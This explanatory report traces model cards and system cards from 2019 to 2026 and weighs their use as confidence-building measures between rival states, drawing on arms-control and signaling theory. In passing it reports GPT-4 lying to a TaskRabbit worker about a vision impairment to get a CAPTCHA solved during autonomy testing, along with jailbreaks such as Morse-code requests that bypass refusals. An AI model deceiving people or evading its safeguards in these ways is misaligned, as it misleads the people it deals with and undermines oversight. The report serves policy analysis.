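# Model cards and system cards as confidence-building measures for foundation models

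## From model cards to system cards, 2019 to early 2023

A model card is a document that a developer publishes alongside an AI model, giving the model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and describes the model as people use it, inside a product with filters, rules and monitoring. It covers risks, safeguards and the results of red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities or failures. Both kinds of card began as aids for people who build with AI systems, buy them or live with their effects. In 2023 a workshop proposed that the cards could also reassure rival states and rival developers, as confidence-building measures did in the Cold War.

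The proposal concerned foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of their examples was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished but serves as the common base for many others. Every model that developers build on it also inherits its flaws. A base model is a foundation model after its main training but before the further training that makes it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

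A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, often voluntary, that makes one party's capabilities or intentions easier for another to understand, which lowers the risk of unintended conflict. Crisis hotlines between capitals are the best-known example. Governments also invited foreign observers to military exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for an attack, and exchanged data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) explain in the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that states never have perfect information about each other, and that predictable behavior leaves less room for misreading. *Military Confidence-Building Measures*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines military CBMs as procedures involving national defense organizations. Private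 companies develop most foundation models, however, so Shoker and colleagues use a looser definition that includes non-governmental measures.

### The 2019 model card

Model cards began as a response to a run of failures in commercial products and at first had nothing to do with international security. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her research with others later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Researchers had also found biases in criminal justice tools and in software for spotting abusive comments. These errors came to light only after the models were in use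 and the people they harmed had complained. Prospective users could not have known about them beforehand, because any documentation a model had contained very little about how well it worked and for whom.

As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. They compared it to the datasheets of the electronics industry, which describe how a component performs under different test conditions. A card has nine sections, and they filled in two sample cards. The table below lists each section with its entry from the first sample, which describes a classifier that labels faces in photographs as smiling or not smiling.

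| Section | What the developer discloses | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, license, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses outside the model's scope | Finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
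| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of these the tests cover | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity may matter; the tests cover age and gender |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, reasons for choosing them, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
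| Training data | The same details where possible; otherwise at least the make-up of the data by group | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and who would suffer them, steps to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures, and the work infers no new information about them |
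| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps, further tests, advice on use | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The expected readers of model cards were AI practitioners, developers of other models, software engineers, policymakers, organizations deciding whether to adopt a system, technically informed individuals, and people affected by a model's output, who might use a card to seek a remedy. Rival governments were not among the expected readers. Like an honest developer, most of the expected readers broadly want a model to suit its use.

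### How an average hides a group

The seventh section of a model card is the most important. Mitchell and colleagues wanted it to report disaggregated evaluation, meaning results for each group and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they described a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

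The smile detector shows the same effect in numbers. One of its four error rates is the false discovery rate, the share of the detector's "smiling" labels that are wrong:

false discovery rate = wrong "smiling" labels ÷ all "smiling" labels

Suppose the detector labels 1,000 faces as smiling. The figures in this table are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper.

| Group (invented figures) | "Smiling" labels | Wrong labels | False discovery rate |
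|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Younger men | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Older women | 200 | 9 | 4.5% |
| Older men | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

A developer who reported only the average would give 6 percent. Splitting the results by gender gives just under 9 percent for men (35 of 400), and splitting them by age gives just under 10 percent for older people (29 of 300). The 20 percent figure for older men appears only when the developer splits the results by both gender and age.

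In the real results, too, older men had a much higher false discovery rate than the other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed a larger share of the men who were smiling. The two errors matter to different users. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might be a poor choice for a diverse audience, would work best where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, and could improve with further training on pictures of older men.

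The second sample card covered the first and fifth versions of a classifier that scores online comments for "toxicity". The first performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card is therefore reliable only if the developer updates it with every release.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". If training data was proprietary or subject to a non-disclosure agreement, they asked only for basic facts about its make-up, and they did not expect companies to reveal secret training techniques. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether intentional or not. They therefore wanted cards to be used alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing (attempts by analysts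 to make a model fail) and better channels for user feedback. The design's one built-in check was that developers should test on datasets open to third parties, so that a skeptic with access to the model could repeat the tests.

### From models to systems

The model card template fits foundation models badly. A smile detector does one thing, so its developer can list the sensible uses and count the errors. GPT-3, however, could take on a new task from a plain-language description. Bommasani and colleagues noted that nobody had specifically trained it to do this or anticipated that it could. They also observed that a specific system with specific users is easier to reason about than a model that may end up in any number of unforeseen products. The developer of such a model cannot list everything that might belong under "intended use" and "factors".

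The system card grew out of a related problem at Meta, which *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits with formalizing the concept. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Such a product combines several models with ordinary software and human reviewers, and the same image classifier may flag harmful content in one place and recommend pictures in another. A card for the classifier alone would not explain either outcome. Procope, Cheema and colleagues, in the technical paper behind the prototype, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed a diagram of the whole system, links to a model card for each component and a walkthrough with a sample input. They expected system cards to be hard to keep current, because companies constantly retrain and replace components,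 and warned that a detailed card could help an attacker reverse-engineer the system. To reduce that security risk, they tentatively suggested giving different readers different levels of detail.

Meta's prototype system card explained a product to its users. OpenAI adopted the name but focused the document on risk. In April 2022 it opened DALL·E 2, which makes images from text descriptions, to a limited number of trusted users and published a paper on the system's risks and limitations. The paper summarized initial findings on potential risks and measures against them, according to its opening lines, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. OpenAI also warned of a risk beyond the product itself, that merely demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it, in a passage quoted by a press report in the AI Incident Database. Some of the safeguards were outside the model,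 such as the text filters that OpenAI described improving in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI was still using the format in April 2026, when it published the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) for a new image model.

### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI released the *GPT-4 System Card* with the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. A post on the forum LessWrong, titled *GPT-4*, gave the card's length as 60 pages. In a footnote, OpenAI named model cards, Meta's system cards and its own DALL·E 2 paper as inspirations, and said the card often covered the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

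A 2019 card mainly reports a model's error rates, whereas much of the GPT-4 card covers what could happen when the model succeeds at a task. The GPT-4 card's twelve risk areas include familiar risks such as bias and invented facts, but also weapons proliferation, cybersecurity, influence operations and "risky emergent behaviors". OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields from chemistry to nuclear risk. It acknowledged that the selection favored people with academic or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking, Western countries.

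For the weapons tests, red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough for someone to build a weapon, but it could help people without scientific training find and understand public information. The testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, and many of its answers were too vague or faulty to use. In the hacking tests, GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities and draft convincing phishing emails, but it performed poorly at building working exploits.

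OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the overall task. However, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) or test the final version, and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require both.

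The card's "Acceleration" section comes close to the concerns of arms control. In it, OpenAI worried that competition between developers would erode safety standards. It asked expert forecasters how the way it released GPT-4 might affect the race, and they predicted that delaying release by a further six months and publicizing it more quietly would both slow the race. A separate evaluation found that GPT-4 was most likely to affect international stability by increasing demand for competing products in other countries.

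The card compares an early version of GPT-4, which followed instructions but had minimal safety measures, with the version at launch. It focuses on these two rather than the base model, which OpenAI's experts had found hard to use. OpenAI had filtered erotic text out of the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. It also used automated classifiers and human reviewers to enforce its rules, with warnings, suspensions and bans for users who broke them. By OpenAI's own measurements, the launch version was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of test prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5.

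OpenAI warned that it had picked the sample prompts to illustrate particular dangers, that users could still get around the safeguards with "jailbreak" prompts, and that the underlying ability to produce harmful content remained in the model. The company has since changed the document. The copy on its website includes a passage about requests in Morse code that bypass refusals and produce images through DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released only later in 2023.

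The GPT-4 system card lacked some of what Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. Its pages on bias contain qualitative findings and sample answers instead of error rates by group. In the accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware and computing power, the construction of its dataset and its training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The 2019 proposal had allowed for trade secrets but still asked for basic facts about the training data. It also asked for tests that outsiders could repeat. A reader with access to GPT-4 could repeat the toxicity test, but the weapons findings rested largely on experts' work with early versions of the model that OpenAI did not offer to the public.

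## What the 2023 workshop proposed

Less than five months after the GPT-4 system card appeared, OpenAI published the proceedings of a workshop on AI and international security. Its Geopolitics Team had held the event with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society heard presentations and then broke into groups to design confidence-building measures. The 23 named authors (Shoker et al.) include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Other participants chose to remain anonymous. The authors did not speak for their organizations, so the proceedings committed no company to anything. None of the named authors gave a Chinese or Russian affiliation, although the measures were meant to reassure rivals.

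The workshop listed six types of measure: model and system cards, crisis hotlines, incident sharing, ways of marking AI-generated content, joint exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. The proceedings also use "transparency report" loosely for documents like these cards. In a September 2023 summary, Shoker and colleagues acknowledged that all six measures still needed a roadmap with timelines and named people in charge.

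### The danger of misreading a machine

Shoker and colleagues worried about conflicts that neither side wants. An AI system might malfunction during a standoff, or leaders and operators might use one badly and make a tense situation worse. Uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave can also keep a state from signaling its intentions clearly. A rival sees only the result, such as a drone crossing a border, and has to guess whether anyone ordered it.

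Shoker and colleagues' fullest example predates foundation models. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defense system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. By their account, the system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew stayed with the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, had correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment and did not tell the Vincennes.

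Treaties seemed a poor fit for the risks of foundation models. The UN talks on conventional weapons cover what governments recognize as weapons, and a language model that summarizes intelligence reports is not obviously one. A confidence-building measure needs fewer parties than a treaty and no binding promise, and states can revise or drop it as the technology changes. That flexibility matters because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when red teamers test it.

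### The case for cards

States rarely join security agreements that reveal much about their own abilities. A workable measure therefore has to give a rival useful information without revealing anything the rival could copy, and Shoker and colleagues thought that model and system cards could do this.

Workshop participants argued that model and system cards can help policymakers write rules and talk to other governments. In a card, a developer describes what a system is for, where it fails and what red teamers found, much as manufacturers do in aerospace and medicine. Many policymakers need this information, since they can hardly reassure another country about capabilities they do not know exist in their own. Readers of a card do not need access to the model, and a developer can disclose that its model gives good answers about a type of weapon without revealing the research details that would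 let someone else rebuild the model.

The last step depends on a claim by Shoker and colleagues that performance and safety are separate pursuits in AI research. For example, a model's ability to produce information about nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. If the two are separate, rivals could cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research secret. Commercial developers already do something like this when they publish their safety tests but not their training methods.

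The separation is less clean in a card than in a laboratory. Much of a system card's value comes from its red-teaming results, and a finding that a model speeds up weapons research is a finding about performance. A rival could not build the model from that finding, but would learn that such a model is possible and roughly how good it is, which is the kind of information states often guard.

### What a card might have added in Libya

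Shoker and colleagues asked that cards for foundation models in defense also cover the risks that arise when people and machines work together, and the risk of overreliance. They argued that this information could help outside observers understand a system's behavior after an accident or an escalation, and pointed to a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone.

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reproduces the passage that started the argument about the Kargu-2. It comes from a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on a 2020 offensive by Libyan government forces. The panel wrote that retreating enemy troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged"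 by combat drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

Several publications then suggested that robots might have hunted people down on their own for the first time. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel had not said for certain that a drone acting without supervision had killed anyone. Turkish officials rejected the story. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defense procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. Unnamed Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor (2021) that the drones had flown themselves only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike.

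Nobody outside could settle the matter. The analyst Zak Kallenborn observed, in an article that Rešlová reprints, that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in either mode. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also found little reliable evidence in the paperwork, arguing that a contractor's boasts about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a user's denials. Even taking the drone apart might not reveal what it can do.

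A good card would have helped with part of this, because its readers could have learned how often the drone's vision system mistook its targets, what the operator saw on the screen and which steps needed a human decision. But the manufacturer already advertised that the Kargu-2 could attack on its own. The dispute was over how soldiers had used it on particular days, and an investigator would want the operator's logs for that. The drone was also not a foundation model, and Shoker and colleagues used it only as a related case to show how hard such human-machine teams are to interpret.

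A follow-up article, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), makes a better case for disclosure before an incident. It describes a hypothetical state that has published a known vulnerability in one of its systems. If that vulnerability later causes an incident, the state's claim that the system malfunctioned is more believable because it disclosed the fault beforehand. A government could list many faults in advance to prepare such excuses, so investigators would still have to check that the listed fault matches what happened.

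Cards can build confidence only if the right people see them. Shoker and colleagues complained that developers post many system cards on code repositories such as GitHub, which policymakers seldom visit, and write them in a way that people outside machine learning can find hard to follow. They wanted cards to be readable and easy to find. However, the proceedings do not discuss how one card could be both a plain summary and a document detailed enough for a rival's engineers to test.

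### The model that outsiders cannot test

Shoker and colleagues acknowledged that outside parties can have trouble verifying a card. Many developers keep their models private. Others offer the public a version that differs from the one described in the card, which makes the distinction between a base model and a fine-tuned model a security problem.

Suppose a developer reports that its base model can explain a dangerous laboratory technique, then trains the model to refuse such requests and releases that version. A foreign analyst who repeats the test gets a refusal. She cannot tell whether the model still has the ability, the developer removed it, or the original report was wrong. She would have the same difficulty checking a report that the base model lacked the ability. Shoker and colleagues thought this problem was especially serious between adversaries, who may have reasons to exaggerate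 or under-report their base models' capabilities.

Workshop participants described cards as often documenting the base model. The GPT-4 card mostly covers an early instruction-following version instead, which outsiders also could not obtain. The launch version was trained further to be more helpful and less harmful, but *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) found that it completed a few more tasks than the early version on a pilot set of tests. These tests covered skills a model would need to copy itself and survive without human help. The difference was small, but a reader who took the early results as a description of the released model would have underestimated it.

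Further training can also undo safety measures. Shoker and colleagues mention GPT-4chan, which someone made by training an open model, GPT-J, on posts from the forum 4chan. It had a model card on Hugging Face, which later restricted access to the model and eventually removed it. When a developer releases a base model openly, outsiders can test it directly, but they can also change it in ways its model card doesn't cover.

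### Joint testing

Because of these limits, Shoker and colleagues wanted other activities to support the cards, above all collaborative red teaming. People from several companies or countries would probe a model together, so they could see for themselves what it does instead of depending on the developer's summary. The 2024 article explains that without access to tests, parties could bluff about their AI in either direction.

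Two precedents made the idea look practical. At the hacker convention DefCon in August 2023, several AI companies worked with the White House to let attendees red-team their models. In cybersecurity, NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia runs an annual exercise called Locked Shields, which drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Testing a language model also takes less specialized skill than attacking a network, since it mostly involves asking questions and judging the answers, so a diplomat or a biologist can take part. Shoker and colleagues later suggested private exercises between two or more states, modeled on diplomatic war games. The visitors would watch a model's behavior in a controlled setting and learn little about how its owner built it. If trust grew, the parties might then exchange their test prompts.

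Both precedents involved friendly parties, or at least companies under one government. Shoker and colleagues concede that even simulation exercises can be difficult to organize where trust is low, so joint exercises are hardest to arrange between the states that most need them. American arms-export rules also restrict the sharing of some technical information with foreigners, and many companies therefore test their models only on information outside those controls. A joint exercise with the same limits would leave out some of the knowledge that most worries governments. Shoker and colleagues also do not explain how visitors would know that the model they were shown was the one the host actually uses.

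A more basic problem, raised by later research, is that the answers depend on the instructions given to testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 cases of red teaming and finds that these instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the kind of harm and what testers were allowed to do. In simulations with AI agents as red teamers, certain properties of the instructions predicted how often attacks succeeded. The paper concludes that readers cannot interpret results without the instructions that produced them. Rivals who test together would therefore have to agree on instructions first. Even then they would see only part of what a model can do, since, as the 2024 article notes, nobody has time to ask a large model everything.

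### Publishing procedures

The proceedings offer a milder alternative for states that find all this too intrusive. A government could publish its procedures for making sure its models are safe without disclosing anything about the models themselves. Shoker and colleagues describe several degrees of openness. The most open would be to share testing methods, which some researchers hope even adversaries could develop together. A government could also publish the minimum performance it requires before buying a system. It would reveal less by naming the officials who must approve worrying capabilities, or by simply defining which capabilities need that extra approval. The closest existing example was Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Shoker and colleagues thought it had made some progress toward clarity but had not satisfied everyone.

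Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had made a similar proposal in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They noted that the United States already encourages other countries to review the legality of new weapons strictly, yet does not share its own reviews. It could likewise encourage strict testing of military AI without sharing its own tests. They also pointed out that a rival that learns to test its systems properly will have better weapons as well as fewer accidents. Governments would have to decide whether that worried them more than an adversary's unreliable AI.

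Procedures reveal less than red-teaming results, which makes them easier to publish but less effective against the original danger. A foreign ministry that reads a rival's approval policy learns that the rival claims to be careful, but not what its models can do or whether anyone followed the policy during an incident.

### Access and belief

Model cards are acceptable to a cautious state because a developer can publish one without giving outsiders access to its model. But without that access, readers cannot check the card's claims and have little reason to believe them. Joint testing addresses this problem by requiring the developer to grant some of the access that the card let it withhold.

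Arms control has long had this difficulty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call it a trade-off between transparency and security, and analyze it with a model of two states. One may try to arm in secret, and the other watches and can punish it. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes known at once. If the effort fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. So:

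chance of exposure = λ + τ(1 − λ)

In a hypothetical case where λ is 0.1 and the watcher has only its own spies and satellites, with τ at 0.05, the chance of exposure is 14.5 percent. If inspections raise τ to 0.5, the chance rises to 55 percent. A deal can last only if the likelihood and consequences of exposure outweigh the gain from cheating. But inspectors also learn things that would help their side in a war, and if they learn too much, their own government may break the deal to exploit the advantage. Where this trade-off is severe, no amount of inspection satisfies both states.

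Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it thought the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it, and the world took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Limits on large warships between the world wars worked better because foreign spies could count the ships without needing permission.

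A card asks much less of a state than an arms treaty does because it imposes no limits, but the arithmetic is still useful. A card that nobody can check leaves τ about where the rival's own intelligence services had put it. The assumption that successful arming becomes known at once also fits warships better than software, because a state could train a powerful model in secret. A model that anyone can use is the closest equivalent to a warship in plain view, and a rival can test at least some of its card's contents without the owner's help. Rivals most want to understand military models, which they cannot test this way.

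Publishing also carries some risk for the publisher. Coe and Vaynman warn that readers can infer what a voluntary report leaves out. For example, an analyst might learn something from a military card that discusses tanks at length and never mentions ships. Limitations are sensitive too, because a list of the conditions in which a targeting system fails is useful to anyone who wants to hide from it.

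Some workshop participants also worried that too much information can be dangerous even when it is accurate. States often hold back from escalating because they distrust their own intelligence about an adversary. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on submarines that could retaliate after a first strike because the enemy cannot find them. If machine learning improved sensors enough to locate those submarines, they would lose much of their value as a deterrent. Shoker and colleagues still judged that accurate information generally favors stability. An ordinary card would rarely reveal anything so decisive, but the example undercuts the assumption that each additional disclosure makes the world safer.

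### What the 2019 card had that this one lacks

Verification was a milder problem in 2019, and Mitchell and colleagues proposed to address it partly with public test data covering both typical and deliberately hard cases. For a model meant for a particular workplace, for instance, one test set would match the people who work there, and another would add children, the elderly and others on whom the model might perform poorly. They also expected commercial pressure to help, since buyers could compare cards and would favor developers who filled them in.

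Much of this disappeared when the subject changed to security. A developer can safely publish the photographs of smiling celebrities used to test a smile detector, but publishing good test questions about nerve agents, with the correct answers, would itself be dangerous. A rival government also can't respond to a vague card by taking its business elsewhere, as a customer can. False statements are harder to correct for, too. Someone selling a smile detector is tempted to overstate how well it works, and a buyer can allow for that. A state might overstate a model's capabilities to deter an enemy or understate them to avoid alarm, so a reader doesn't know which way to adjust.

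Another workshop proposal would restore a little of the old check. Shoker and colleagues suggested that developers share datasets for testing refusals, built from information that is already public but sometimes hard to find. Different companies could then run the same tests and compare results at fairly low risk. The tests would show whether a released model refuses requests about known dangers, but very little about what the base model could do for the government that holds it.

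## Whether a rival would believe a card: the debate since late 2023

A foreign analyst who cannot repeat a developer's tests can still ask why the developer published the results. If a careless developer would have published much the same card, the analyst learns little from it. This reasoning comes from economics and the study of crises between states, and since late 2023 researchers have applied it to AI companies and to governments that use AI.

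### Talk, cost and proof

Cheap talk is a statement that the sender can make without effort or penalty, whether it is true or false. It can still be credible. The captains of two ships on a collision course, for example, can trust each other's radio messages because neither gains by lying. Cheap talk is harder to trust when the sender would benefit from the reader's mistake.

A costly signal is a statement or act that leaves the sender worse off if it proves false or if the sender breaks a promise it contains. Many researchers also use the term for acts that leave the sender worse off in any case. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses two animals to show that some signals are harder to fake than others. A gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which only an agile animal does well. Poisonous frogs have bright colors that warn predators off, but harmless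 frogs with similar colors get the same protection. Where faking is easy, making a signal costly can help keep it honest, as long as honest senders can bear the loss. A card's general assurances are closer to the frog's colors, since any developer can write them. Detailed test results take more work to fake, but a developer can still invent them or leave out the bad ones.

Verifiable disclosure is a third case, in which the sender may stay silent but can't lie, because the reader can check whatever the sender discloses. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, connect it to cheap talk by imagining a lie detector. The sender's statements are cheap talk if the detector's alarms are random, and verifiable disclosures if the detector is perfect. Most claims in a card fall between these extremes. A reader with access to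 a model can check its reported toxicity score fairly well, but can hardly check a report on a base model that the developer keeps private.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what happens when readers can check every claim. As an invented example, suppose five developers have true safety scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and every developer wants to look as safe as possible.

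If nobody publishes, readers assume that each developer has the average score, 6. The developers with 10 and 8 publish because they gain by doing so. Readers then infer that a silent developer has 6, 4 or 2, which averages 4, so the developer with 6 publishes too. The remaining two average 3, so the developer with 4 also publishes, and readers correctly conclude that the last silent developer has a 2. Economists call this process unraveling. It requires no disclosure mandate because readers treat silence as bad news.

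Unraveling fails if readers cannot check the scores. All five developers can then claim a 10, so readers ignore the claims, and a silent developer looks no worse than the others.

It also fails when developers have innocent reasons for silence. Suppose readers can check the scores, but publishing gives away secrets worth 3.5 points to each developer. The developer with 10 still publishes and ends up with 6.5. The developer with 8 would end up with 4.5, so it stays silent, because readers assume that silent developers average 5. A defense ministry is in roughly this position. If it publishes no card, a rival cannot tell whether its systems are unsafe or merely secret. The ministry may also never have run the tests, and so have no results to publish or hide.

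### How far a card should move a reader

The value of a reassuring card depends on how much more often careful developers publish one than careless developers do. In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful developers publish a reassuring card 90 percent of the time. Careless developers do so 80 percent of the time without outside checks, but only 20 percent of the time with them.

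| Invented figures | No outside checks | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developers that publish a reassuring card | 90 | 90 |
| Careless developers that publish one | 80 | 20 |
| Chance that a developer with a card is careful | 90 of 170, or 53% | 90 of 110, or 82% |
| Chance that a developer without a card is careful | 10 of 30, or 33% | 10 of 90, or 11% |

The card raises the reader's confidence from 50 percent to only 53 percent without checks, but to 82 percent with them, even if the wording is identical. Checks also make readers more suspicious of a developer that publishes no card, which is how unraveling begins.

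A rival government would probably start by giving less than even odds that the developer is careful. If it started at 10 percent, an unchecked card would raise its estimate to 11 percent and a checked card would raise it to 33 percent. A check that satisfies a friendly customer may therefore not convince a rival.

Checks can also be wrong. The 20 percent figure could come from an auditor who stops three in four of the careless developers' cards. If the same auditor wrongly stopped one in ten honest cards, a published card would still raise confidence to 80 percent. If the auditor instead stopped no honest cards but caught only half of the careless ones, it would raise confidence to 69 percent. Pawlick and colleagues prove a related result, that detectors that catch more lies encourage more honesty than detectors that avoid false alarms. Their model assumes that the sender always gains when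 the reader guesses wrong. This is true of a hacker or a careless developer, but not of a careful one, who wants the reader to guess right.

### The GPT-4 card as a signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published in October 2023. They distinguished four kinds of signal by when the sender bears the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes that cost. The last column of the table applies their scheme to system cards.

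| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | An example from CSET | What it could mean for a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if the sender breaks a commitment | A public commitment to test AI models | A promise in the card to withhold any model that fails a stated test |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities | Months of expert red teaming |
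| Installment costs | Later, whatever the sender does | Sustained verification of AI systems | Retesting and a new card for every version |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can recover some of it | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | Testing tools that also help the developer repair its products |

A card is therefore not necessarily cheap talk. But a developer can pay for red teaming without intending to act on the results, and breaking a promise hurts it only if somebody finds out.

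Imbrie and colleagues examined the GPT-4 system card as a case study. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks had received the card well. It seemed less successful as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company's other actions overshadowed it, above all the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous research preview, and presumably did not publish similar safety tests for it because many customers already used the underlying model, GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's success nevertheless alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed up internal product reviews. OpenAI also faced criticism over copyright, the working conditions of people who labeled its data, and jailbreaks.

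CSET's *Decoding Intentions* contrasts system cards with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic gave up possible revenue, which the paper classes as an installment cost. Giving up revenue is stronger evidence of caution than publishing a document, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was holding back a finished product or did not have one ready. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about such costs differently from governments, so a foreign ministry might not give Anthropic's lost revenue much weight.

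Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, reprimanded her for the paper, which he considered dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Her criticism was therefore itself a costly signal, which praise from a board member would not have been.

*The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication from DGI, describes how Anthropic released a 244-page system card on April 7, 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was keeping from the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model's hacking abilities were too advanced for a broad release, and gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. Its willingness to forgo sales made the warning in the card easier to believe. But the warning also advertised the model, and most readers could not check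 it because they had no access. A foreign government that did believe the card would have learned that an American company had an unusually capable hacking tool, which might not have reassured it.

### Why an aggressive state would pay too

A rival could believe that a developer tests its models carefully and still fear that a state will use them for aggression. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers an extreme case, in which other countries fear that the United States will use powerful AI to threaten their survival. AI may never be technically capable of giving a country that much power, but a government that expected it to might attack first.

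Private companies' cards matter here because foreign governments may not distinguish the companies from the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power.

Patell and Guest argue that costs with purely informational effects will struggle to separate restrained states from aggressive ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 units to either kind of state, and that an aggressive state expects to gain another 5 by exploiting its advantage later. A restrained state would accept a cost of up to 10 units to look harmless, while an aggressive one would accept up to 15. The aggressive state would therefore accept any cost that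 the restrained state would. Sunk costs and installment costs both have this flaw, because the state bears them however it behaves afterwards.

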